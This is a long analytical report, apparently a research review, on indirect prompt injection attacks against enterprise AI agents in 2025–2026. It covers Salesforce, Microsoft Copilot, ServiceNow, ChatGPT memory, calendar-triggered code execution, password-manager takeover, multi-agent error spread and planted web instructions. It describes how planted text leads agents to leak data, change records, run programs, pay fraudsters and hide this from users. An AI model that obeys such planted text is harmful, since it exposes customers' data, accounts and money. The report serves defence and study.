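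In its demonstration, Zenity took company names, deal sizes and email addresses. The agent's permissions determined how much more an attacker could have taken. 三村 (2026) notes in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that the agent in Zenity's test environment could read the accounts table, which holds existing customers, as well as the leads table. An agent that only sorts new enquiries may not need access to accounts. Without that access, the same planted instruction could have exposed other leads but not existing customers' accounts.

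The planted record also stayed in the database after the first attempt. Antipov points out that every later request about the same lead gave it another chance to work.

The published repair dates differ slightly. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, writes that Salesforce resolved the issues by fully fixing the Trusted URLs flaw on 18 August. 三村 and Antipov report that Zenity confirmed that repair on 19 August, clearer labelling of Slack messages on 20 August, and the last change, which made the agent ask users to confirm Slack actions by default, on 21 September. For the full set of repairs, 21 September is the better date, because the August repair to Trusted URLs did not stop the agent from posting in Slack. Customers were therefore exposed to at least one of the flaws for 16 weeks after Zenity's report.

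Poireault also says the attack needs no interaction from the victim, which leaves out the employee's request. SalesBleed has no CVE number, the identifier companies usually use to track software flaws, so a customer who relied on CVE lists would not have found it.

### Does closing the way out work?

ForcedLeak and SalesBleed come close to a controlled test of this question because both involved the same product, form and kind of data. Between the two, Salesforce made a serious attempt to restrict where data could go, but within a year researchers had found new ways to get it out.

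The 2025 repair was still worth making, because it stopped the attack Noma had reported and Zenity had to find a fault in the filter to get past it. Salesforce's engineers could then correct that fault permanently, which nobody can do with a model's tendency to follow planted text.

Leaks are hard to prevent because data can leave a product in more ways than its makers realize, and they add new ones without thinking of them as such. A company that connects Agentforce to Slack so its sales team can get answers there also gets Slack's link previews, which send requests that Agentforce's filter has to anticipate. ShadowLeak sent data out through a tool for reading web pages, and PipeLeak apparently used email, which Salesforce had given the agent on purpose.

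In December 2026, a year and a half after EchoLeak, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that an email stayed in the inbox until the user made an ordinary request. The data then left through an image, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran. According to Microsoft's documentation, the closed environment for running code could not contact the outside, but in this case it could. Microsoft fixed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

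三村 describes Trusted URLs as one layer of defence that was never meant to prevent prompt injection itself. That is fair, but it leaves the rest of the protection to other layers, which Salesforce added one action at a time. By April 2026 it required confirmation before an agent acted by email, but in June Zenity could still make an agent post in Slack without confirmation. The statement "Remediated the specific scenario described" was accurate, but this approach is weak because the next researcher only needs a different scenario. Requiring confirmation for every action visible to other people would have covered both email and Slack.

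Requiring an employee's confirmation can stop an agent from sending an email or posting a message, but an image or link preview sends its request as soon as the answer appears, before the employee has anything to confirm. Antipov compares SalesBleed to a flaw that researchers found the same month in the coding tool Kiro, where data could leave before the user pressed the button to allow it.

According to Poireault, Zenity argues that any agent is at risk if it reads records from outsiders, displays links or images, and has access to sensitive data. This is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, with the display of links and images as the route by which data leaves. Salesforce's repairs concentrated on that route. ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed suggest that companies should also reduce one of the other two risks, for example by denying the agent that reads new leads access to customer records.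 This would sacrifice some convenience, because the agent could no longer check whether an enquiry came from an existing customer.

### SearchLeak

Varonis found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, named SearchLeak, that allowed what *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) calls one-click theft. Microsoft patched it before Varonis published its findings on 15 June 2026.

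SearchLeak needed a click, which made it easier to prevent in some respects. Mail filters can inspect links, and employees can learn to distrust them, though this link led to a genuine Microsoft site. In other respects SearchLeak was the stronger attack. The attacker did not need Copilot to retrieve a particular email, because the link delivered the instruction. Training a model to give retrieved text less authority than the user's query also offered little protection, because the instruction replaced that query.

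PointGuard AI's *Copilot SearchLeak Turns Search Into a Data Drain (CVE-2026-42824)* lists emails, calendar entries, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and login codes among the data an attacker could reach. Login codes usually expire within minutes. A zero-click attack that waits for an employee to ask a question would probably get an expired code, because the attacker cannot choose when the attack runs. In SearchLeak, the attacker could request a code and send the link at the same time, so the code might still have worked if the recipient clicked quickly.

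### The cases compared

The last column of the table uses three grades. "Starts itself" means the outsider's message starts the agent. "Ordinary request" means an employee unknowingly sets off the attack during normal work. "One click" means the victim has to follow a link or do something similar.

| Case | Entry point | What set it off | Systems reached | Way out | Reported and fixed | Real misuse | Grade of zero-click |
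|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlayer | Emails, invitations, shared files, tickets, support cases | Varied by product | Six products and systems connected to them | Varied by product | Made public 6 August 2025 | None known | Mixed |
| ShadowLeak | Email | Request for research on emails | Gmail | ChatGPT's browsing tool, on OpenAI's servers | Reported 18 June 2025, fixed early August | None known | Ordinary request |
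| ForcedLeak | Public lead form | Request to process a lead | Salesforce customer records | Lapsed domain that Salesforce still trusted | Reported 28 July 2025, fixed by 8 September | None known | Ordinary request |
| GeminiJack | Email, invitation or shared document | Routine search | Email, calendar, documents | Image in the answer | Reported June 2025, fixed by December | None known | Ordinary request |
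| ShareLeak | SharePoint form | The submission itself | Data available to the Copilot Studio agent | Destination the attacker controlled | Found 24 November 2025, fixed 15 January 2026 | None known | Starts itself |
| PipeLeak | Public lead form | Request to process a lead | Salesforce customer records | Probably email | Fixed by April 2026 | None known | Ordinary request |
| SearchLeak | Link to a Microsoft site | Click on the link | Email, calendar, OneDrive, SharePoint | Request made by Bing | Fixed before 15 June 2026 | None known | One click |
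| SalesBleed | Public lead form | Request to process a lead | Salesforce customer records, Slack | Image address that the filter misread; Slack link preview | Reported 1 June 2026, fixed 19 August to 21 September | None known | Ordinary request |
| ReLeak | Email | Ordinary request to Copilot | Work emails, chats and files | Image, saved-file link or code | Fixed 17 September to 15 November 2026 | None known | Ordinary request |

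Only ShareLeak, as its discoverers described it, and the Copilot Studio attack in AgentFlayer clearly started without a request from an employee. A company can find the agents that start on an outsider's message, since someone had to set up each trigger, and can give those agents very few permissions. It cannot guard against attacks that begin with an employee's ordinary request in the same way without restricting the assistants its employees use all day.

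All these findings come from companies that sell security products. Zenity's *Salesforce Agentforce Security Platform* advertises protection for Agentforce, and Radware ended its account of ShadowLeak by inviting readers to try its protection for agents. Their commercial interest probably affects how they label attacks, as with AgentFlayer's "0click", and it certainly affects which attacks they publish. A security company has little reason to publish an attack that failed, so nobody can use these cases to estimate what share of products is vulnerable.

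The suppliers' responses suggest that most of the flaws were real and not trivial. OpenAI acknowledged ShadowLeak, and Google changed its product in response to GeminiJack. Salesforce confirmed ForcedLeak and said it had dealt with PipeLeak. Microsoft confirmed ShareLeak and patched SearchLeak and the three ReLeak routes. The public evidence for SalesBleed comes mainly from Zenity, which tested the repairs itself, and Poireault's report includes no statement from Salesforce. AgentFlayer is the hardest to assess because Zenity's summary does not report how each supplier responded.

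The evidence that nobody misused these flaws is weaker than the table may suggest. Cato knows of no misuse of ReLeak, and 三村 found no misuse of SalesBleed in public material. For most of the other cases, "none known" means only that no theft has come to light, and victims might not have noticed one. A Salesforce customer can at least search its stored leads for planted text, but a company hit by ShadowLeak would have had an email that resembled ordinary business mail and no sign on its own network that data had left.

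## Misled agents that act and instruct other agents, late 2025 to 2026

In most cases so far, a misled agent copied private data somewhere an outsider could read it. From late 2025, researchers also got agents to change records, run programs and hand work to more powerful agents. An agent with few abilities of its own can therefore do as much harm as the strongest agent it can call on.

### A help-desk ticket recruits a second agent

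ServiceNow sells software that large organizations use to run help desks and other internal services. Its Now Assist agents can find each other and share a task that one cannot finish alone. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security for business software, described how a planted instruction could exploit this cooperation.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, created a user who could open help-desk tickets but could not read anyone else's. As that user, he opened a ticket and planted an instruction in its description to copy a restricted ticket's text into his own. An administrator then had an agent categorize the ticket. That agent could read and summarize tickets but could not do the copying, so the software looked for a suitable agent and found one that could read, create and update records. The second agent copied the text, and Costello read it by opening his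 own ticket.

AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, because one misled agent passes the planted instruction to another with more access. In other tests, Costello got agents to give administrator rights to a user and to email the contents of records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

Three default settings made the handover possible. The standard language models supported searching for other agents, agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and each agent became discoverable once published. An administrator who published two agents for unrelated purposes had therefore connected them without deciding to.

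The attack also required the agents' tools to run without a person's approval. AppOmni does not report how many customers allow this for tools that change records, so its findings do not show how many were exposed. AppOmni (2025) also announced a monitoring service for ServiceNow's agents on 19 November, the day it made the findings public, so it had a commercial interest in them.

### How every check can pass

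ServiceNow's access rules worked correctly at each step. The attacker was allowed to write in his own ticket. The administrator was allowed to read the restricted ticket and edit the attacker's. The two agents belonged to the same team, so one was allowed to call the other. Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the interaction, in this case the administrator, so the attacker's text led both agents to use permissions he didn't have. This is known as a confused deputy problem.

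The error appears only when the reading and the writing are considered together. Copying text from one record to another is safe if everyone who can read the destination may also read the source:

readers(destination) ⊆ readers(source).

The attacker could read the destination but not the source, so the copy broke this rule. Ordinary access control does not enforce the rule because it checks each read and each write separately. FIDES compares who can read the source with who can read the destination, so it would have blocked the copy, as long as the labels stayed on the data when one agent passed it to another.

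Handovers also hide where an instruction came from. When the first agent acts on a stranger's ticket, the second agent receives the instruction as a request from the first. A filter that checks only incoming tickets will miss that request, and a filter that does check it may not flag it, because one agent asking another to update a record looks normal.

### OMNI-LEAK

AppOmni showed that such a chain was possible, but not how often one would succeed. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a simulated company. It used a common design in which a coordinating agent, the orchestrator, splits the user's request among specialized agents. One specialist queried a staff database and another sent emails. Neither knew the other existed, which should limit the damage if an attacker misleads one of them.

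The database had a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only for users with permission, so an attacker could not ask for the numbers directly. Instead, the researchers planted an instruction in a department name in the public table and had a user with access to the private table ask a harmless question about departments. In a successful attack, the database agent read the planted instruction, retrieved the numbers and returned them to the orchestrator with a request to email them. The orchestrator then had the email agent send them to the attacker.

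Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each with one version for an attacker who knew the database's structure and one for an attacker who did not. They ran each of the 20 versions ten times with every combination of five user questions and three database sizes, for a total of 3,000 runs on each of five models. They counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the right address.

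In a variant without the email agent, the attacker tried to get the numbers copied into the public table. The table below shows the average number of user questions per successful attack, as a range across the three database sizes.

| Model | Email, structure known | Email, structure unknown | Copy to public table, structure known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–13 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 | 3–4 |
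| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 | 8–10 |
| o4-mini | 500 or no success | No success | 16–100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success | 9–12 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that resisted the email attacks, but it leaked the numbers about once in ten questions when the attack asked for a copy in the public table. Naik and colleagues' claim that every other model was vulnerable and Claude Sonnet 4 was not therefore holds only for the email attacks. The wording of the attacks was otherwise almost identical. In the logs of the email version, the model regularly identified the planted text as suspicious. Naik and colleagues suspect that its training had included phishing attempts with suspicious email addresses. This would fit Ye and colleagues' view that current defences rely mostly on an attack's resemblance to known ones.

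The researchers also combined their most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, with their least resistant, GPT-4.1 mini. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the specialists, the attack succeeded about once in every six to 16 questions, because GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction and the orchestrator could no longer recognize it as an attack. With the roles reversed, the attack succeeded at most once in every 84 questions. A company that can afford only one strong model should therefore use it for the agent that reads outsiders' text, even if the orchestrator's job seems more demanding.

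All five questions concerned the department field, so these rates apply only to questions that touch the planted text. The email agent could also write to any address, which a careful company would not allow. Naik and colleagues warn that even a rate of one in 500 could leak data within five days at a company of 100 people. That assumes 100 relevant questions a day, all from people with access to the private table, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Users might also notice something wrong, because GPT-4.1 answered only 62% to 78% of the questions correctly during an attack, compared with 92% to 100% without one.

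In October 2026, Zenity reported that an attacker could use one misled agent to gain access to others without having to mislead them too. According to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), a summary of a report in The Decoder, one publicly accessible agent on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore platform could be made to reveal its own temporary credentials. The platform's default role gave those credentials power over every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region, so an attacker could read those agents' private conversations and change their long-term memory. Making the other agents more resistant to planted instructions would not have helped, because the attacker reached them through the platform's permissions.

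### Instructions that stay in memory

Most planted instructions stop working when the conversation ends, unless the assistant reads the same message again. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that an instruction saved in a mock assistant's notes could persist after a reset. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a similar attack on ChatGPT, which can save facts about a user and use them in later chats.

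OpenAI had foreseen part of this danger and stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat once it had used a connector, which kept instructions in emails out of memory. ChatGPT also refused to open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. But it could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. Radware planted instructions in a file, and ChatGPT saved them to memory when the user shared the file. In every later chat, ChatGPT followed these instructions before answering the user, including one to go back to an email from the attacker for further instructions.

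OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, which is how ShadowLeak had sent data out. Radware found a way to send data without altering any address.

Radware (2026) announced ZombieAgent as a zero-click vulnerability. That label fits the version that arrives by email and takes effect when the user asks for something involving Gmail. The version that persists in memory requires the user to share the attacker's file once, a step Radware counts as one click when describing another file attack. The distinction matters because a company can warn employees about unfamiliar files, but employees can hardly avoid receiving email.

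Radware also altered a medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led to harmful advice. The user may never connect the advice with a file shared weeks earlier. A company can limit the problem by trusting memory no more than the least trusted material in it. Any chat that loads the memory would then start with the same restrictions as one that has just read a stranger's file.

Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware claims a 100% success rate for one version but does not give the number of attempts. Bugcrowd, which handled the report for OpenAI, reproduced the attack.

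### Calendar entries that lead to action

A calendar entry is a good place to plant an instruction because outsiders can send invitations and people ask assistants to act on them. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* mentions a January 2026 finding by the security company Miggo that invitations could make Google's Gemini leak private data. Two other cases in early 2026 went beyond leaks.

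Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that users of Anthropic's desktop program can install with one click. They run on the user's computer with the user's full permissions. In LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, a user asks Claude to check the latest calendar events and take care of them. One event contains instructions to fetch and run a program. Claude reads the instructions through the calendar connector and carries them out through another extension that can run commands. Whoever wrote the event could then control the computer.

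LayerX did not disguise the instructions. It argues that a human assistant would take the user's request to mean sorting out scheduling conflicts. But people also put tasks in their calendars, and an assistant told to take care of them might reasonably do so if the user had written them. Claude's mistake was to treat a stranger's event as if the user had written it. Following OpenAI's advice to make specific requests would have helped, because a request only to list events would have given Claude no reason to run anything.

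LayerX rated the flaw 10 out of 10, but the score would be 9.6 if it took the user's request into account. According to Geordie AI, another security vendor, a new installation of Claude Desktop cannot run code, so the attack works only if the user has enabled both the calendar connector and a tool that runs commands. LayerX does not report how many of the more than 10,000 users had enabled both.

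The second case, PleaseFix, involved Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity whose agent can click, type and navigate for the user. Zenity (2026) described two attacks that began with a calendar invitation and took effect when the user asked Comet to handle it. In one, the agent read files on the user's computer and sent them to the attacker. In the other, it accessed the user's account with 1Password, a password manager.

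Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* explains that 1Password's browser extension could stay unlocked for up to eight hours and would sign in to the 1Password website automatically. Comet's agent could therefore open the account without breaking any protection. It could send out a stored password. In a further demonstration, it changed the account password and sent the attacker what was needed to take over the account. Comet then told the user that it had dealt with the meeting.

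A second authentication step at sign-in would have kept the attacker out of the account even with the new password. It would not have protected the stored passwords, because the agent had the user's permission and read them while the account was open.

### Agents that make suggestions unasked

Some agents watch a user's notes and activity and, without being asked, suggest things that might be useful. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a company plants instructions in the description of a product it sells.

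The seller in the study knows nothing about the user and gains no access to private data. Its general instructions tell the agent to keep the product in focus, connect it with whatever the agent knows about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The agent then supplies the personal reasons. For example, if its notes show that the user had trouble setting up a similar product, it can point out that this one is easy to set up and offer to prepare a checklist. Each statement may be true, but the agent has chosen it to serve the seller.

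Wang and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments, with GPT-5 as the agent and six other language-model set-ups playing the user. Each test condition contained 144 cases in which the user chose among three products. The seller's product always met the user's basic requirements, but in a third of the cases it was worse than the alternatives in quality and cost. Users chose the seller's product more often with the planted instructions than with neutral product descriptions, by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. The share rose in all 18 combinations of environment and user model.

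These effects are large, but models playing users may be easier to persuade than people spending their own money. The study also did not test whether defences would detect the planted instructions. It is mainly useful for showing an attack that permission limits do not address, since the private data stays with the agent, no tool exceeds its authority, and the user approves the purchase. The attacker's goal here is to get a person's approval, which was a safeguard in the false-invoice example. A company could respond by separating product facts from the seller's other text and showing its agent only the facts.

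### How errors spread without an attacker

An agent can also pass on a false statement that nobody planted, because language models sometimes make things up. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tracked such errors through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second made calculations, the third wrote the text and the fourth reviewed it. Each agent after the first received only the previous agent's output.

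The researchers changed 346 figures after the first stage, most of them by 15% to 40%, and counted how many errors survived in the final reports. Without any checks, 60.7% of them did. A check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%, but checks at every handover reduced it to 16.2%.

The reviewing agent missed errors because it had no access to the filings and could check only whether the report was internally consistent. A false cost figure leads to a false growth rate and then to a sentence explaining the growth, and by that stage the report is internally consistent despite the error. Without the filings, GPT-4o caught 72.0% of errors after the first stage and 50.9% after the last.

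Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the final check could only detect errors, while the checks at the handovers could also pass on corrections. A final check that sent bad reports back might have done much better. The checks also compared figures with reference values that a company may not have. The experiment used older models, and results could differ in subjects where facts are harder to verify than in finance.

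The results also show why a company should not assume that several checks protect it much better than one. The three checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. If they had missed errors independently, only 10.6% (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) would have got past all three. In fact 23.1% did, almost as many as got past the first check alone, because the later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already caught.

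Repetition can make an error more convincing when agents talk to several other agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how agents can reinforce an error until they all agree on it, even though none was confident of it at first. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that agents may treat another agent's unsupported claim as evidence, and that the claim gains credibility each time it is repeated.

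Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled this process. If each colleague who repeats a claim has an independent chance β of convincing an agent, then *k* colleagues convince it with probability

1 − (1 − β)<sup>*k*</sup>.

The researchers estimated β at 0.37 for systems in which agents share their messages widely. At that value, one colleague would convince an agent 37% of the time, and three would convince it 75% of the time. Three colleagues who all got the claim from the same source provide no more evidence than one, but the agents do not take this into account.

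Xie and colleagues also provide the closest comparison of accidental and deliberate spread, using six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. To imitate an accident, they put an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, the notice spread to every agent, including those meant to review the others' work. For the deliberate attacks, they inserted a false claim in a message. When stated plainly, the claim reached the final result in 0% to 47% of runs, and in most settings in fewer than 12%. When presented as company policy or an urgent security matter, it reached the final result in 32% to 100% of runs, and in five of the frameworks always in at least 76%.

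The tests of the outdated notice and the false claim differed too much to show that accidents spread more easily than plain attacks. The notice was part of an agent's own instructions, which models are trained to rank above other text, whereas the claim arrived in an ordinary message. The researchers also used different measures: the number of agents that adopted the notice and the number of final results that contained the claim. The statements that spread all appeared to have authority, which an attacker can add on purpose but an accidental error has only by chance.

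An attacker can also choose which agent to mislead first. In two frameworks with a central coordinating agent, a false statement that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with a subordinate reached only 10% or 16% of them. An accidental error can begin with any agent, and most are subordinates, so it is less likely to start with the coordinator. Naik and colleagues' results show that a subordinate can still do serious harm if the coordinator trusts its report.

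Rewording makes both accidental errors and planted falsehoods harder to detect. It turned Singh and Pawar's wrong figures into plausible sentences, and it hid the planted instruction from Claude Sonnet 4 in OMNI-LEAK. Companies can reduce this problem by passing the original material along with each agent's output. But comparing a report with its source catches only accidental errors. If a report repeats a false account number from a fraudster's invoice, it matches its source, so a company also needs to know who wrote the source and what that person has the authority to decide.

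Early checks save work in either case. In one framework, Xie and colleagues found that agents had done an average of one round of contaminated work before a correction at the second step, and 3.9 rounds before a correction at the sixth. Their defence, which traces each claim to its origin and checks doubtful ones, kept the falsehood out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

### Who should prevent it?

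Suppliers and researchers mostly agreed on what had happened in these cases. They disagreed about who should have prevented it.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that ServiceNow told AppOmni its agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello accepted that the behaviour was intended, and said this was why the discovery was alarming. He attributed the danger to default settings that "are easy to overlook". ServiceNow's position is reasonable in that customers want agents to cooperate and can turn the feature off. It is weaker on the defaults, since ServiceNow chose to put agents in the same team automatically. A warning in the documentation helps only customers who read it and realize that it applies to them.

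Anthropic had a stronger case for declining to fix the extensions issue. It said the attack "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, and described the extensions as local tools that users choose, install and give permissions to. A spokesperson added that the victim must have allowed the tools to run without prompts, and advised the same caution as with any other third-party software. Geordie AI's account of the default installation supports part of this, because a user had to do more than install Claude.

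Roy Paz of LayerX replied that AI tools are useful only with deep access to a user's data and systems, but that their makers do not consider themselves responsible when something goes wrong. He called for a shared responsibility model that makes clear who must secure each part. LayerX also argues that calendar data should never be passed to a tool that runs commands unless the user has agreed to it at least once.

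Anthropic's reasoning does not account for that last argument. A user who approves a calendar connector and a command tool separately may not realize that together they let anyone who can send an invitation run programs on the computer. Comparing them with other third-party software misses this, because an ordinary calendar program does not pass an invitation's text to another program as a command. Anthropic could warn users about the combination, or require confirmation whenever outside text leads to a command, without taking either tool away. However, a user who has switched off confirmation prompts has removed the safeguard most likely to stop the attack, and no supplier can fully protect that user.

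PleaseFix involved two suppliers, Perplexity and 1Password. 1Password said the root cause was in Perplexity's browser, and Perplexity changed the browser before Zenity published its findings. Perplexity improved detection, made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, and let companies bar the agent from chosen sites. 1Password added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask before filling in a password. Zenity Labs says the two options together would have stopped the attack, but 1Password left them off by default. The Decoder also notes that the default configuration remains exposed.

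1Password correctly said that its encryption and sign-in had not failed. But it knew that an agent would be working in the same browser as its extension, because it had announced a partnership with Perplexity in September 2025 to bring the extension to Comet. 1Password chose convenience when it left automatic sign-in on for Comet users, and turning it off by default would have been safer.

Bargury, whose company reported PleaseFix, called it "not a bug" but "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems". ServiceNow argued from much the same premise that it had nothing to repair. Both are right that no single line of code was at fault, but a supplier can still change a default for all its customers at once, even if it cannot fix the model's weakness.

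CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) describes the wider debate as whether suppliers must ship secure products or customers' security chiefs must adjust the settings. Until suppliers do more to secure their products, customers have to do it themselves. When a supplier calls a behaviour intended, customers should expect no patch and perhaps, as with SalesBleed, no CVE number.

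AppOmni advises ServiceNow customers to require approval for tools that change records or send email, and to put agents in separate teams with only the abilities each task needs. It also advises checking that the setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval is off. Separate teams are the more dependable measure because they do not rely on anyone reading approval requests. An agent can still follow a planted instruction, but the separation limits which other agents it can recruit.

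LayerX recommends keeping MCP connectors off any system where security matters. Few companies will go that far, and there is a much stronger case against combining access to outside messages with tools that run commands than against connectors in general. A company could allow calendar access on most computers and keep tools that run commands on separate machines that can't receive outside messages. It can also block browsing agents from password managers and payment sites.

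ServiceNow's own experience supports such limits. Cross (2026), in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*, reports that the company's security testers persuaded an agent built for routine personnel requests to change employees' salaries. Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, disclosed the test in September 2026. Cross presents it as a gap in permissions rather than a failure of the model. Cross describes the agent as having read access to salary records, but it could have changed them only if someone had also granted it write access or failed to deny it. If ServiceNow's own staff can overlook that, its customers need defaults that withhold write access until someone requests it.

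## Attacks outside the laboratory, 2025 and 2026

Researchers staged almost all the attacks described so far, usually on their own accounts and data. It is harder to establish how often such attacks have happened to real victims, partly because reports tend to mix four kinds of evidence. Planted text found online shows that someone wrote it, but not that any agent read it. An attempt is the use of such text against real agents or their users, whether or not it worked. A confirmed effect is a case in which an agent outside a test followed the text's instructions. A measured loss is an established amount of data or money that the victim lost. By December 2026 there were thousands of examples of planted text and a handful of known attempts, but very few confirmed effects and almost no measured losses.

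### Planted instructions on the public web

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. This sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, in groups when they shared a pattern and individually when the pattern was unclear. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real planted instructions. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight of every million pages searched.

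The researchers found another 3,312 cases through two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. These extra cases help describe what people plant, but not how common it is, because they retrieved only pages that matched a phrase.

In the Common Crawl material, site operators had planted 80.6% of the instructions on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that others publish on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% (220 instructions) were in user comments and similar contributions. A stranger's email or web form submission is most like the comments, because the writer plants text in a system that someone else runs.

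The table lists the aims that Khodayari and colleagues identified. Some instructions had more than one aim, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the agent, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Keep personal or copyrighted material from automated reuse | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the agent's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
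| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the agent's own instructions | 13 |

Of the 13 planted instructions in the last row, nine were meant to extract the agent's own instructions and four were meant to extract other secrets. The typical author was therefore a site owner annoyed by automated visitors, and data thieves were very rare. Much of the text was also old. Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained a planted instruction at that time.

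To test whether these instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarize pages containing 100 of them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received only the plain text of the page. Closed-source models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, followed it in five of 800 runs. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as an attack but then followed it.

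These rates somewhat understate how vulnerable the models were, because some pages were too long for a model to process in their original format and were counted as failed attacks. But the models had no tools, and getting a model to write nonsense instead of a summary doesn't show that it would send out a customer list.

The search could find only familiar English phrases, and it would have missed a site that shows planted text to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. The count is therefore a minimum for the public web. No public archive copies mailboxes, customer databases and support queues, where the attacks on office assistants begin, so the count is almost no guide to how common planted text is there.

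In April 2026, Google published a similar search of several monthly Common Crawl collections. Its Gemini model sorted the matches by intent before people checked them. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google counted planted text, not attacks on anyone. It gave no totals, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The collections vary between two and three billion pages, and Google does not mention adjusting for their size, so part of the rise may reflect a larger collection.

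Most of the text Google found seemed to come from individual site owners who were joking or experimenting. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. It still expects attacks to grow in number and quality, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use their own agents to reduce the work.

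### Websites that ask agents for money

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two live frauds aimed at agents in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which Mascellino (2026) covered in a news report of the same title. One site posed as software documentation and contained text, hidden from human visitors, that instructed agents to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler linked ten code repositories under one account to this site and others like it. The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed agents to treat it as the real DeBank site.

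Unlike most of the text in the web studies, these were apparently attempts to get money. Zscaler then built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit and no real funds, and ran it with 26 models. Four paid for the licence: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the false DeBank site in one test condition. No model accepted it when the real site was available for comparison. An agent that pays suppliers would probably benefit in the same way from a list of known addresses.

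Zscaler measured these results in a closed test, though it calls them "measurable real-world impact". The closest thing to evidence of a real victim is that the fraudsters' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that none of them matched the small amount the site requested. Even a matching payment would not have proved that an AI agent sent it, because the site asked human visitors for the same fee.

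OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organization's incident database, nevertheless describes the two campaigns as "resulting in financial losses". Nothing on Zscaler's page supports this. The database's entry on Capsule Security's findings had a similarly misleading title, so counting entries will probably overestimate the damage.

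Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suggested to SC Media that the fraudsters kept the amounts small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If so, this kind of fraud could succeed for a long time before anyone reported it, because few victims would look into a $3 charge. A thousand such payments would bring in $3,000. Banker recommends human approval for every payment an agent makes, which would at least bring small charges to someone's attention.

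### Criminal tools for sale

Press reports in the second half of 2026 described criminals selling tools for indirect prompt injection. The primary source is *Notes from Underground*, which the email security company Proofpoint published in July. The company's researchers found sellers on closed criminal forums offering software that generates emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. Subscriptions started at around $150 a month.

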